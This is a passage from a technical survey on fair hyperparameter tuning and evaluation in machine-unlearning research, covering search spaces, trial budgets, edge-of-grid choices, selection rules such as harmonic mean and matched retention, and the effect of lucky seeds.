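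- **No official code.** Rebuild the method from the paper, ask its designers about anything the paper leaves out, and try to reproduce at least one published number before using the method as a baseline. If the number doesn't return, list the method as unconfirmed. A new defence that outscores it hasn't yet beaten the published one.

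## How do the search space and the tuning budget decide which method wins?

Whoever runs a hyperparameter search has to choose which values the search can try and how many trials each method gets. Either choice can change which method performs best.

### One configuration for every method

The smallest possible search is a single trial for each method, with all methods sharing one configuration. This takes little compute, is easy for readers to check, and stops researchers from tuning their own method more than the baselines. It also keeps everything else equal when two methods differ by one term in the loss.

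In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) present an unlearning method for multimodal models, which answer questions about images as well as text. The method, MMUnlearner, is meant to stop a model from recognising a person in a photograph while preserving what the model knows about that person from text. They compared it with four baselines and used the same learning rate, number of epochs and batch size for all five methods "to ensure fair comparison". They adapted these values from the official code of two benchmarks, so there is no sign that they picked them to favour their own method.

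The table gives their results for one benchmark and one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are accuracies on questions about images, in per cent.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| KL minimisation | 42.4 | 44.9 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 44.2 |

MMUnlearner clearly removed the most, but the baselines hardly changed the model. Even gradient ascent lowered the score by only 2.6 points on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set. Changes this small are what we would expect if the baselines had too little training. On the other benchmark, KL minimisation left Qwen2-VL's accuracy on both sets of image questions unchanged, at 67.0 and 70.9 per cent.

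MMUnlearner beats four baselines at this setting, but we can't tell whether the baselines would have matched it with a higher learning rate or more epochs. Huo and colleagues found that even minor changes to the hyperparameters on the second benchmark reduced models' accuracy to 0 per cent, and they say they don't treat that benchmark's results as decisive.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with KL minimisation and with RMU at two learning rates, using identical settings for both methods each time. They scored each method by its average performance on the retain set minus its average performance on the forget set, measured on examples they hadn't used for training. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL minimisation seemed to do nothing, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

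Both comparisons treated the two methods equally but gave opposite results, and a team that ran only one comparison would not have known this. Huo and colleagues trained the same LLaVA model with a learning rate of 0.00002, which lies between the other two rates. This makes it more plausible that their KL minimisation baseline was undertrained, but doesn't prove it, because their data and training length were different.

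There may be no single learning rate that suits every method. When Chew and colleagues later searched separately for each method on LLaVA, the best rate they found for gradient ascent was 0.000001. For IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, it was 0.0002, 200 times higher. The difference between the two objectives probably explains much of the gap. Gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit, so large steps soon damage the model. IDK trains the model towards fixed answers, and its gradient shrinks as the model learns them.

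IDK also shows how a shared learning rate can make a working method look useless. Chew and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-VL with pictures of fruit at four learning rates, and it worked only at the highest, 0.0002. At the other three, up to 0.0001, accuracy on the forget set was essentially unchanged after eight epochs.

Shared configurations are nevertheless common in this field. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for multimodal unlearning and classify five as using one configuration for all methods, two as using separate settings for each, and one as unspecified. They are inconsistent about PEBench, a benchmark on removing fictitious people and events. Their table lists it as having separate settings, but their introduction cites it as an example of identical ones.

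The original paper is unclear on this. In *PEBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a single training setup, with one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001, but also say they followed each method's original implementation as closely as possible. The label in the table may come from the released code, which Chew and colleagues used to classify benchmarks whose papers don't explain their choice. Either way, at least five of the eight benchmarks used a shared configuration.

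If Xu and colleagues did use the single setup throughout, their results suggest that it was too strong for one task and too weak for another. All six methods made the model forget the chosen people almost completely, but its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember fell from 97.5 per cent to between 4 and 21 per cent. On events, one of the same methods scored 0.21 for forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the model without any unlearning.

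Gradient difference kept the most on the people task, at 21 per cent, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its retain loss. They may be right, but none of these six models is usable, and the methods could rank differently at a setting gentle enough to keep the models usable.

### What happened when every method had its own search

Chew and colleagues then compared nine methods after searching hyperparameters separately for each. They tried four learning rates for most methods, and also varied a second hyperparameter for three of them. The methods had to remove real knowledge about people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had learned before any fine-tuning. The scores below are again the retain average minus the forget average on unseen examples, calculated from their detailed results. A score near zero means the method damaged both kinds of knowledge about equally, or did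 nothing.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| IDK | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL minimisation | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| No unlearning | −3.8 | −1.5 |

SCRUB trains the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers to the forget questions.

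Chew and colleagues conclude that simple methods win. In their comparison, gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on one model and second on the other. The newer MANU came sixth and fifth, although it had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark.

The new ranking can't be attributed entirely to the searches, because Chew and colleagues also changed the knowledge to be removed and tested on unseen examples. To isolate the effect of the searches, they would also have needed to report results for all nine methods under a shared configuration on the same data. The reversal between RMU and KL minimisation is better evidence about tuning because only the learning rate changed. All the runs also used a single seed, so the order of IDK, KL minimisation and SCRUB on LLaVA, which lie within 3.3 points of each other, could easily be due to chance.

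On LLaVA, the separate searches picked a learning rate of 0.00005 for both KL minimisation and RMU. The second shared comparison had used that same rate, and it gave the same winner. So a shared configuration can give a fair result, but Chew and colleagues couldn't have known that this one was fair without trying other values.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much larger test of tuned baselines, compared 18 unlearning methods for image classifiers on nine combinations of dataset and network. For every method and combination, it ran three searches of 100 trials each, then used the best configuration on ten models trained from different seeds. The main comparison needed 18 × 9 × (3 × 100 + 10) = 50,220 unlearned models, and the whole study used more than 100,000.

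The task was to make a model behave as if it had never seen a random 10 per cent of its training images. Cadet and colleagues measured this partly by retention deviation, which compares the accuracy of the unlearned model, a, with that of a model retrained without those images, b:

deviation = |a/b − 1| on the retain set + |a/b − 1| on the forget set + |a/b − 1| on the test set

A lower score is better, and zero means that all three accuracies match. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a standard network called ResNet18, the original model scored 0.85, almost entirely because it was too accurate on the forget set. Gradient ascent scored 1.61, worse than no unlearning. It cut accuracy on the retain set to about a third of what it should have been. The best method scored 0.04.

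Plain fine-tuning, which only continues training on the retain set, scored 0.05. Across the nine combinations, it tied for first on retention deviation, placing in the top group eight times. It ranked third on a test of whether an attacker can tell which images the model was trained on. Many papers had used fine-tuning as a baseline, and Cadet and colleagues observe that researchers tended to run methods with default hyperparameters. A new method that beat untuned fine-tuning might not have beaten the tuned version.

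Gradient ascent had the same number of trials and never reached the top group. It was in the worst group seven times, and once it failed to produce ten usable models. When Cadet and colleagues added a retain term, which makes it close to gradient difference, it was in the top group five times and the middle group four times. Chew and colleagues also found gradient ascent near the bottom and gradient difference near the top, with different models and a different task. These results suggest that gradient ascent does badly because of its objective, not because researchers neglected to tune it.

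The study has two limits. First, Cadet and colleagues didn't run the same comparison with default settings, so we don't know how much the search improved fine-tuning. Second, a model can forget which photographs it was trained on without losing any general knowledge, but a defence against misuse has to remove knowledge, which further training on harmless text alone would probably not do.

### How many trials each method gets

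The number of tuning trials affects which method wins, even when every method gets the same number. Some methods work tolerably with almost any configuration, while others work very well with a few configurations and badly with the rest. A small budget favours the first kind and a large budget favours the second.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make this visible. Instead of one best score, researchers report the best score they would expect after n trials, for every n up to the number they ran. If V is the score of one randomly drawn configuration, the expected best is

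E(n) = Σ v [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the possible scores v. All n trials score v or less with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, and all of them score less than v with probability P(V < v)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the best of the n trials scores exactly v.

Take an invented example in which higher scores are better. Method A always scores 0.60. Method B scores 0.80 with a tenth of its configurations and 0.40 with the rest. A's expected best is always 0.60. For B, the formula gives

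0.40 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.80 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ

because 0.9ⁿ is the probability that all n trials miss the good configurations.

| Trials per method | A's expected best | B's expected best | Chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.440 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.609 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.751 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 99% |

The method with the higher expected score changes at seven trials, so based on these averages, a team that stops at six would report a different winner than a team that runs seven. We would still learn little from a single comparison at seven trials, because A would win almost half the time, as the last column shows.

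Dodge and colleagues compared two models for judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple classic method, had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten tuning trials. With more trials, a neural network overtook it.

Unequal budgets cause a larger problem, because they can make a method appear to outperform an identical copy. Suppose researchers rename method B, give the renamed copy 20 trials and run the original once as a baseline. The copy's expected best result is 0.751 and the baseline's is 0.44, so the copy leads by 0.31 on average. A new method gets a similar advantage when researchers run older methods with published settings, because the trials used to develop the new method count towards its budget even if nobody recorded them.

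Researchers also have to decide whether to count trials or computing time. If one trial takes an hour for A and ten hours for B, then 60 hours of computing allows 60 trials of A but only six of B. A wins this comparison, but B would almost certainly win if both methods had 60 trials. Running times can differ this much in practice. In Cadet and colleagues' tests, at the settings chosen for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, gradient ascent ran about 40 times faster than retraining, and the winning method from a 2023 unlearning competition ran about three times faster than retraining. So 100 trials of the competition winner could take roughly 13 times as long as 100 trials of gradient ascent. Counting trials makes sense if the question is how good each method can get, but counting hours is better for a developer with a fixed budget.

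The formula needs the probability of each score, which researchers have to estimate from their trials. Dodge and colleagues use the observed proportions. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this tends to make the expected best score too low. The calculation is equivalent to drawing n of the observed scores at random, returning each one before the next draw, so it can miss the best score even when n equals the number of trials.

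If a team runs seven trials of method B and the best one scores 0.80, with no other trial matching it, the estimate for n = 7 is only 0.66. Averaged over all the results that seven trials could give, the estimate is 0.553, while the true value is 0.609. This error puts B behind A at a budget where B should be slightly ahead.

Tang and colleagues suggest averaging the best score over every possible group of n different trials, which gives the right answer on average. They also found that the usual confidence intervals for the original estimate work poorly. But in a 2021 follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge and colleagues found that the corrected estimate varies more from one set of trials to another and led to more wrong conclusions about which model was better. The simplest way to reduce both the original estimate's bias and the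 corrected estimate's variability is to run many more trials than the largest n in the comparison.

Both versions assume that trials are independent random draws, so neither applies directly to a grid, where researchers choose the values by hand, or to an automatic search that uses earlier results to choose later trials.

### Which values the search may try

In the example, B's one-in-ten chance of a good score depends on the search space as well as the method. Suppose the researchers cut the space to a third of its size and happen to keep all of B's good configurations. Each trial then has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 0.80, and B overtakes A after two trials instead of seven. If the cut removes all the good configurations, B loses to A however many trials it gets.

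Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that searching one part of the hyperparameter space can lead researchers to conclude that method J beats method K, while searching another part can lead them to conclude the opposite. Both searches can be competent and honestly reported, as in the optimiser comparisons whose results depended on whether anyone had tuned Adam's ε. Running more trials won't help if they all come from the same badly chosen region.

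Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. It can choose the search space and other details of the search, but it has limited computing time. If it can find one search that makes J look better and another that makes K look better, the researcher shouldn't believe either result. They propose concluding that J beats K only if no search within the time limit would have supported the opposite conclusion.

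They prove that a modified form of random search can meet this standard. In practice, researchers run a large pool of random trials, repeatedly draw smaller searches from it and check how often each method wins. They draw a conclusion only if the smaller searches nearly always agree. With seven trials per method, B beats A in 52 per cent of searches, which is too close to support a conclusion. B needs 29 trials per method to win at least 95 per cent of searches.

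The same reasoning applies to the two learning rates shared by RMU and KL minimisation. If both rates are reasonable choices, the results show only that each method wins at one of them, not which method is better in general.

The guarantee covers only the searches that the researchers allow. If they rule out learning rates above 0.00002, for instance, it does not apply at 0.00005. They still have to justify the limits of the search space, using earlier papers, pilot runs or what is known about the method.

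A comparison can give every method the same number of trials but search much wider ranges for some than for others. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning for LLMs* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gave each method 100 configurations, but it searched a tenfold range of learning rates for gradient ascent and only a twofold range for gradient difference. On a logarithmic scale, the usual choice for learning rates, the second range is about 30 per cent as wide as the first.

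Searching a narrow range is a good use of 100 trials if pilot runs have already found the right region. Otherwise, the method may never get a suitable learning rate. In Chew and colleagues' searches, the best rate found for gradient difference was five times higher on LLaVA than on Qwen3-VL, so a twofold range could have included at most one of those two values. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers chose the range as well as how many configurations it contained.

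How the trials are spread across the search space also matters. A grid of ten learning rates and ten loss weights has 100 configurations but tests only ten learning rates. A random search with 100 trials tests 100 different rates and 100 different weights. If performance depends mostly on the learning rate, the random search has a much better chance of getting close to the best rate.

Chew and colleagues saved computing time by varying one hyperparameter at a time. For NPO, they compared three values of β at a learning rate of 0.00001, then four learning rates at the best β. This takes six configurations instead of the twelve in a full grid, but it can miss a good combination if the best β changes with the learning rate.

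Gradient ascent is a limiting case of NPO, so a thorough search should let NPO do about as well, but NPO scored slightly lower than gradient ascent on both models. The gaps are tiny and could be due to chance, but the search may also have missed the right combination of learning rate and β. On LLaVA, gradient ascent worked best at a learning rate of 0.000001, and Chew and colleagues didn't compare values of β at that rate. They also tuned SCRUB's second hyperparameter at a learning rate of 0.00001, but used a rate ten times higher in the end.

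### When the best value is at the edge of the grid

If the best learning rate in a grid is the highest one tested, an even higher rate might do better, in which case the reported score is too low. When the best rate lies in the middle of the grid, the researchers have already tested a lower and a higher rate and found that both do worse.

Chew and colleagues tuned the learning rate for eight methods on two models, and in 12 of these 16 searches the chosen value was at an edge of the grid. Each grid had four values, so if every position were equally likely, we might expect about eight choices at an edge, with about four of those at the highest value. Instead, 11 were at the highest value, so many of the grids probably stopped too low.

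The table gives the learning rates for four of the methods, multiplied by a million to make them easier to read.

| Method | LLaVA: range tried | LLaVA: chosen | Qwen3-VL: range tried | Qwen3-VL: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 to 50 | 50 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| KL minimisation | 1 to 50 | 50 | 2 to 20 | 20 |
| RMU | 5 to 50 | 50 | 5 to 50 | 50 |
| SCRUB | 10 to 100 | 100 | 10 to 100 | 100 |

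KL minimisation is the most important case. It did well on LLaVA at a rate of 50 on this scale, but the grid for Qwen3-VL stopped at 20. At that rate the method had almost no effect, with performance on the forget set falling by only about 2 per cent on image questions and 3 per cent on text questions. A higher rate might make the method work, as it did on LLaVA, or the model might collapse first. One more run at 50 would help to settle this. Until then, the method's seventh place on Qwen3-VL could be a result of where the grid ended.

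First place on Qwen3-VL is also uncertain. SCRUB led gradient difference by 59.0 to 53.6, but the selected settings for both methods were at the top of their grids, and the maximum rate for gradient difference was only a fifth of its maximum on LLaVA. Extending both grids could widen the gap or reverse it.

The usual fix is to keep adding values beyond the edge until performance gets worse. Chew and colleagues would have needed 11 more training runs to add one value to each of the 11 grids that ended too soon, although some grids might have needed a second extension. Researchers who can't do the extra runs can still report where in the grid each chosen value was, so that readers know which scores might improve.

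When the best setting is at the edge of a grid, a wider search wouldn't always have found a better one. Some hyperparameters have natural limits, such as a loss weight of zero, and there is nothing to test beyond them. The only case at the bottom of a grid was gradient ascent on LLaVA, which did best at the lowest learning rate. Even lower rates would change the model less and less, bringing it closer to the untouched model, which scored −3.8 compared with 0.0 for gradient ascent. Extending this grid downwards would therefore probably have gained very little.

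## By which score should each method's configuration be chosen?

After a search, researchers have dozens of trained models for each method and usually report only one. In ordinary training, they keep the model with the lowest validation error. But unlearning has two goals, and settings that improve forgetting tend to damage what the model should keep. Choosing the best configuration therefore requires deciding how much lost ability a given amount of forgetting is worth. The selection rule sets this trade-off, so researchers using different rules can choose different configurations, or different winning methods, from the same trials.

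Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, published some trials that show this. Their method, ATWU, learns which words in a forget example carry the unwanted information and concentrates the forgetting on them. They used it to make a model forget ten public figures, and measured how much of the correct answers' wording the model still produced. Neighbouring facts are related facts that the model should keep. These were ATWU's three best learning rates, multiplied by a million:

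| Learning rate | Overlap on facts to forget | Overlap on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | 0.050 | 0.562 |
| 1.74 | 0.072 | 0.584 |
| 1.37 | 0.100 | 0.610 |

The fastest rate forgets most and the slowest retains most.

### Five rules

F measures forgetting and U measures utility, both from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the trials above, F is 1 minus the overlap on the facts to forget, and U is the overlap on neighbouring facts.

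| Rule | Formula | Rate it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | highest 2FU / (F + U) | 1.37 |
| Difference of retain and forget scores | highest U − (1 − F) | 1.83 |
| Best forgetting above a utility floor c | highest F with U ≥ c | 1.83 if c is 0.55, 1.74 if 0.58, 1.37 if 0.60 |
| Matched utility | bring all methods to the same U, then compare F | none |
| Whole trade-off curve | compare the best U at every level of F | none |

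The difference gives forgetting and utility equal weight at every level, while the harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever is lower. With F at 0.9 and U at 0.6, the difference is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.72. With both at 0.75, the difference is still 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.75. Utility is the weaker score in the three trials, so the harmonic mean favours the rate that protects it. The difference is almost the same across the rates, at 0.512, 0.511 and 0.510.

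Both rules also depend on how researchers scale the scores. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 60 to 50 per cent. The model keeps 83 per cent of its original accuracy, but only 71 per cent of the accuracy it had above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The second scale makes the same damage look worse, so the rules become more likely to select gentler configurations.

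A floor avoids trading one score against the other, as the usefulness limit does in searches for attacks. But a model that scores just below the floor is excluded however well it forgets, and whoever sets the floor has to justify the level chosen.

### A tuning score without privacy

Dorna and colleagues tuned eight methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. The forgetting score combines four measures of how little the model remembers. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with a check that the model's answers about the forgotten authors aren't gibberish.

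They left privacy out of the tuning but included it in the final ranking. Their privacy score asks whether someone testing the model could tell that the forgotten text had been in its training data. Calculating it requires a second model, trained without the forget set, and a developer who had that model wouldn't need unlearning. This is a good reason to keep privacy out of tuning, but it means that they chose each configuration by one score and judged it by another. The table shows the results for five of the methods and for the retrained model, with higher scores better throughout:

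| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Harmonic mean without privacy | Harmonic mean with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

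AltPO trains the model to give plausible but false answers, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. Gradient difference ranks first of the eight methods when the score counts only forgetting and utility, but last when it also counts privacy. It makes the right answers so unlikely that the model no longer behaves like a model that never saw them.

The model in the bottom row never saw the forgotten authors, but it scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess parts of the answers. Its tuning score, the harmonic mean without privacy, works out at 0.47. (Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 in both rankings, apparently because they carried over the figure with privacy.) At 0.47, it would rank below six of the eight methods, although it is the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate. The tuning score rewards methods for scoring far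 above this model on forgetting, so it tends to pick configurations that do badly on privacy.

Gradient difference's last place therefore doesn't show how well it could do on all three scores, since one of its gentler configurations might have ranked much higher. SimNPO's first place may be partly due to its grid. If the grid had contained a configuration that forgot far more with little loss of utility, tuning would have selected it, and privacy would probably have been worse.

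Requiring a minimum utility would change which method ranks first. Among these finished models, AltPO forgets the most if utility must be at least 0.90, and NPO does if it must be at least 0.98. Gradient difference falls below both minimums, though again a gentler configuration might pass.

Which ranking to use depends on the reason for unlearning. If a person has asked a company to delete their data, traces of that data are part of the problem, so the ranking should include privacy. A developer removing virology knowledge has little reason to hide that the model once had it, so the ranking without privacy suits that developer better. Dorna and colleagues don't claim to have found the right ranking procedure, and they released the checkpoints so that others can try different ones.

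### Comparing methods at equal retention

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tried to take the trade-off out of the comparison. Before they did so, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO and NPO retained more than gradient ascent, which left no clear winner. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run each unlearning method as usual.
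2. Mix the weights from before and after unlearning, using (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight. If a weight went from 1.0 to 3.0 and α is 0.25, the mixed weight is 1.5.
3. Find the largest α at which the model keeps a chosen share of its original performance on the retain data.
4. Compare how much the mixed models have forgotten.

They measured both forgetting and retention by extraction strength. For an answer of T tokens, let k be the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. Extraction strength is 1 − k/T, so a model that needs three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7. They chose this measure because it ranked models most consistently before and after attacks meant to recover the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues later tested twelve measures in a different way and also found it the most reliable.

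The table gives the calibrated results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning a tenth of TOFU. A good method scores high on the retain set and low on the forget set.

| Method | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| Gradient difference | 0.777 | 0.098 |
| KL minimisation | 0.777 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| RMU | 0.787 | 0.753 |

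Gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO have almost identical retention, so their forgetting scores are directly comparable, and gradient difference has the best score by a wide margin. Gradient ascent retained less than NPO and also forgot less, so any sensible rule would rank it below NPO. Retention is less closely matched elsewhere, ranging across the table from 85 to 95 per cent of the original. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of TOFU, KL minimisation had the best forgetting score, at 0.095, compared with 0.339 for gradient difference, but gradient difference retained slightly more.

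Wang and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent needs a retain loss and can compete with newer methods if the balance between the two losses is well tuned.

Wang and colleagues reject the simpler approach of matching retention by adjusting each method's hyperparameters, because small changes had large effects and even intensive tuning often failed to reach the desired retention. Each adjustment also requires another training run, which mixing avoids. In their main text, they plot four methods on two models, and both scores generally change smoothly with α.

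RMU isn't among those four methods. This matters because the calibration also tests how well a method's effect survives when its weight changes are diluted. A method could lose its forgetting when mixed at, say, α = 0.8, even though a gentler configuration of the same method would have kept it. That might explain part of RMU's poor result, but checking would require a plot of RMU's scores against α. The calibrated comparison suits a developer who is willing to release a mixed model, while one who will release the model as trained needs a comparison of unmixed models.

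Researchers must choose how much retention to require, and that choice could change which method performs best. *GRU* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce the trade-off between forgetting and retention, therefore repeats the calibration at 85, 90 and 95 per cent retention. It reports better forgetting than plain gradient ascent and plain NPO at all three levels, which is more convincing than a better result at only one level.

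Dorna and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for relying on extraction strength alone. It may reliably measure memorised answers, but it can't detect excessive forgetting that harms privacy or measure whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten subject. They also say it is unclear whether configurations should be chosen by a different score from the one used to rank methods. They admit that their own benchmark has the same weaknesses to a smaller degree.

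The two teams disagree less about gradient difference than it appears from their rankings. Both find that it does well when methods are scored only on forgetting and retention. It falls to last place only when Dorna and colleagues add privacy to the score. Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't measure privacy because doing so requires a retrained model.

### Tuning on a cheap substitute

The score that researchers care about is sometimes too expensive to calculate for every trial. Yüce and colleagues had another language model grade their final models' answers to several paraphrases of each question. To measure forgetting, they took the worst result across all attempts, including those where other questions and answers came before the question. One pass cost about $180. If that was the price for one model, evaluating 50 trials would have cost about $9,000 per method.

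They tuned instead on a score that takes less compute, the extraction strength on the retain set minus that on the forget set. On TOFU, they ran 50 trials of each method on a small model, the first with the settings recommended in the method's original paper. On RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, they started from each method's final TOFU configuration, so they may never have tried the original settings there.

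The final score is the percentage fall in the judge's score on the forget set minus the percentage fall on the retain set. On the small model, Yüce and colleagues compared eight methods that give tokens different weights. The four with tuning scores below 0.6 all had final scores below 40 out of 100, so the tuning score did identify weak results. It was much worse at ranking the other four. FUNDIAL, which concentrates forgetting on nouns, came second on the tuning score with 0.712, just behind ATWU's 0.717. It came seventh on the final score with 35.4, compared with 78.1 for ATWU.

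Extraction strength can miss knowledge because it requires an exact match. A model that reproduces a whole answer except for the last token scores zero, because no shorter prefix makes it produce the correct ending. A search that selects configurations by this score may therefore pick one that disturbs the wording but leaves the facts in place. FUNDIAL might have done better with one of its other trials. Researchers could check this by running the compute-intensive evaluation on each method's best five trials instead of only the best one.

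The tuning score also measured nothing outside the two datasets. On the larger TOFU model, a method called JensUn scored 88.3 with the judge, second only to ATWU's 91.7. But the resulting model's answers to ordinary instructions had become very repetitive, and it won only 11 per cent of comparisons with the original model, counting ties as half a win. Yüce and colleagues name RMU, which scored 85.9, as the runner-up, presumably because they don't consider JensUn's model usable. If tuning had required a minimum level of general ability, the search might have found a usable JensUn configuration.

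On RWKU, they departed from their rule once, by using the second-best learning rate for SatImp, one of the baselines, because the highest-scoring rate forgot too little. This lowered SatImp's overlap on the facts to forget from 0.132 to 0.069. They kept the top trials of NPO and DPO, both preference-based methods, although their overlaps were 0.236 and 0.499. The exception may have been reasonable, since none of the three best trials for NPO or DPO forgot nearly as well as SatImp. Setting a minimum level of forgetting before the search, and applying it to every method, would have avoided a separate judgement about one competitor.

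RMU did badly in the calibrated table from Wang and colleagues, but it beat several recently proposed methods in the results from Yüce and colleagues. The two teams used different models, tuning procedures and final scores, so nobody can yet attribute the change to any one of these. Yüce and colleagues think limited tuning had hidden how good some older baselines were.

### Comparing whole curves

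*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) avoids choosing one configuration per method. The paper's own method, PINT, reduces how much a model's internal representations reveal about the next token in the text it should forget. The paper compares PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours of GPU time.

They started from each method's published settings or those in OpenUnlearning. On most benchmarks, they then widened the ranges in both directions until some runs hardly changed the model and others reached the target level of forgetting. Where a small change in a hyperparameter had a large effect, they added intermediate values. The wider ranges make a method less likely to lose because its grid was too narrow.

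For each method, they plotted the models that no other model of the same method beat on both forgetting and utility. They summarised this curve by the area under it:

A = ∫ U\*(f) df, for f from 0 to 1

Here U\*(f) is the highest utility among the method's models that forget at least f. Forgetting is 0 for the original model and 1 at the target, which is either a retrained model's score or a known value such as the score from guessing. Forgetting beyond the target gets no extra credit, so this scale avoids the flaw in the tuning score that Dorna and colleagues used.

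In an invented example, one method has two models, one with forgetting 0.5 and utility 0.9, the other with forgetting 1.0 and utility 0.6. Its area is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. A second method has a single model, with forgetting 1.0 and utility 0.75, so its area is also 0.75. The areas are equal, but the curves show that the second method is better for someone who needs complete forgetting and the first is better for someone content with half.

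PINT's average area was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best of the other methods. The curves show the largest advantage on a test with random noise planted in the training data. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91 per cent of the model's utility, compared with 63 per cent for the best other method.

Even a full curve depends on which measures are on its axes. On MUSE's news articles, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as a retrained model. Shkabrii and colleagues also measured word-for-word reproduction in the same runs. On that measure, the model reached the retrained model's level with 91 per cent of its original utility under PINT, 83 per cent under gradient ascent and 68 per cent under RMU.

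### When the best run is only the luckiest

Whichever rule researchers use, the chosen run's score tends to be too high, because each score depends partly on the random seed and picking the highest one favours lucky runs.

Suppose all of a method's configurations are equally good, with a true score of 0.60, and the seed adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. The expected best of n runs is

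0.60 + σ × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five draws it is 1.16, and for 40 it is 2.16.

| Runs tried | Expected best score | Excess over the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.637 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.643 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.050 |

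If every configuration of both methods is equally good, researchers who try 40 configurations of their own method and five of a baseline will still see their method lead by 0.02 on average, purely by chance. When configurations differ in quality, a larger search can also help by finding a better one.

In practice, configurations do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 40 runs will then score about 0.061 above the average configuration, and the best of five about 0.033 above it. Half of each lead will be luck. The configuration from the larger search is truly better by about 0.014, but the published scores differ by about 0.028.

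Giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't always remove the problem, because picking the best score favours noisier methods. If each method had 20 configurations, all equally good, a method whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds would have an expected best score 0.037 higher than one with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The remedy is to retrain the chosen configuration with seeds not used in the search, and to report only the new runs. In the example with equally good configurations, both methods then score 0.60 on average. With five new runs per method, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so a lead of 0.01 would still be weak evidence that one method is better. The GAN study described earlier used 50 new runs for each selected configuration.

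The recent unlearning comparisons don't go this far. Yüce and colleagues report one run for each final result, citing the cost of computing and judging. Shkabrii and colleagues drew their curves using one seed for all methods on each benchmark. Sharing a seed doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the same data order can help one method and hurt another. Plotting a whole curve doesn't remove it either, because the curve is drawn through the luckiest runs at each level of forgetting.

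The final scores should come from questions that the search didn't use. A configuration that happens to suit the questions used for selection will probably suit them again, even after retraining with new seeds.

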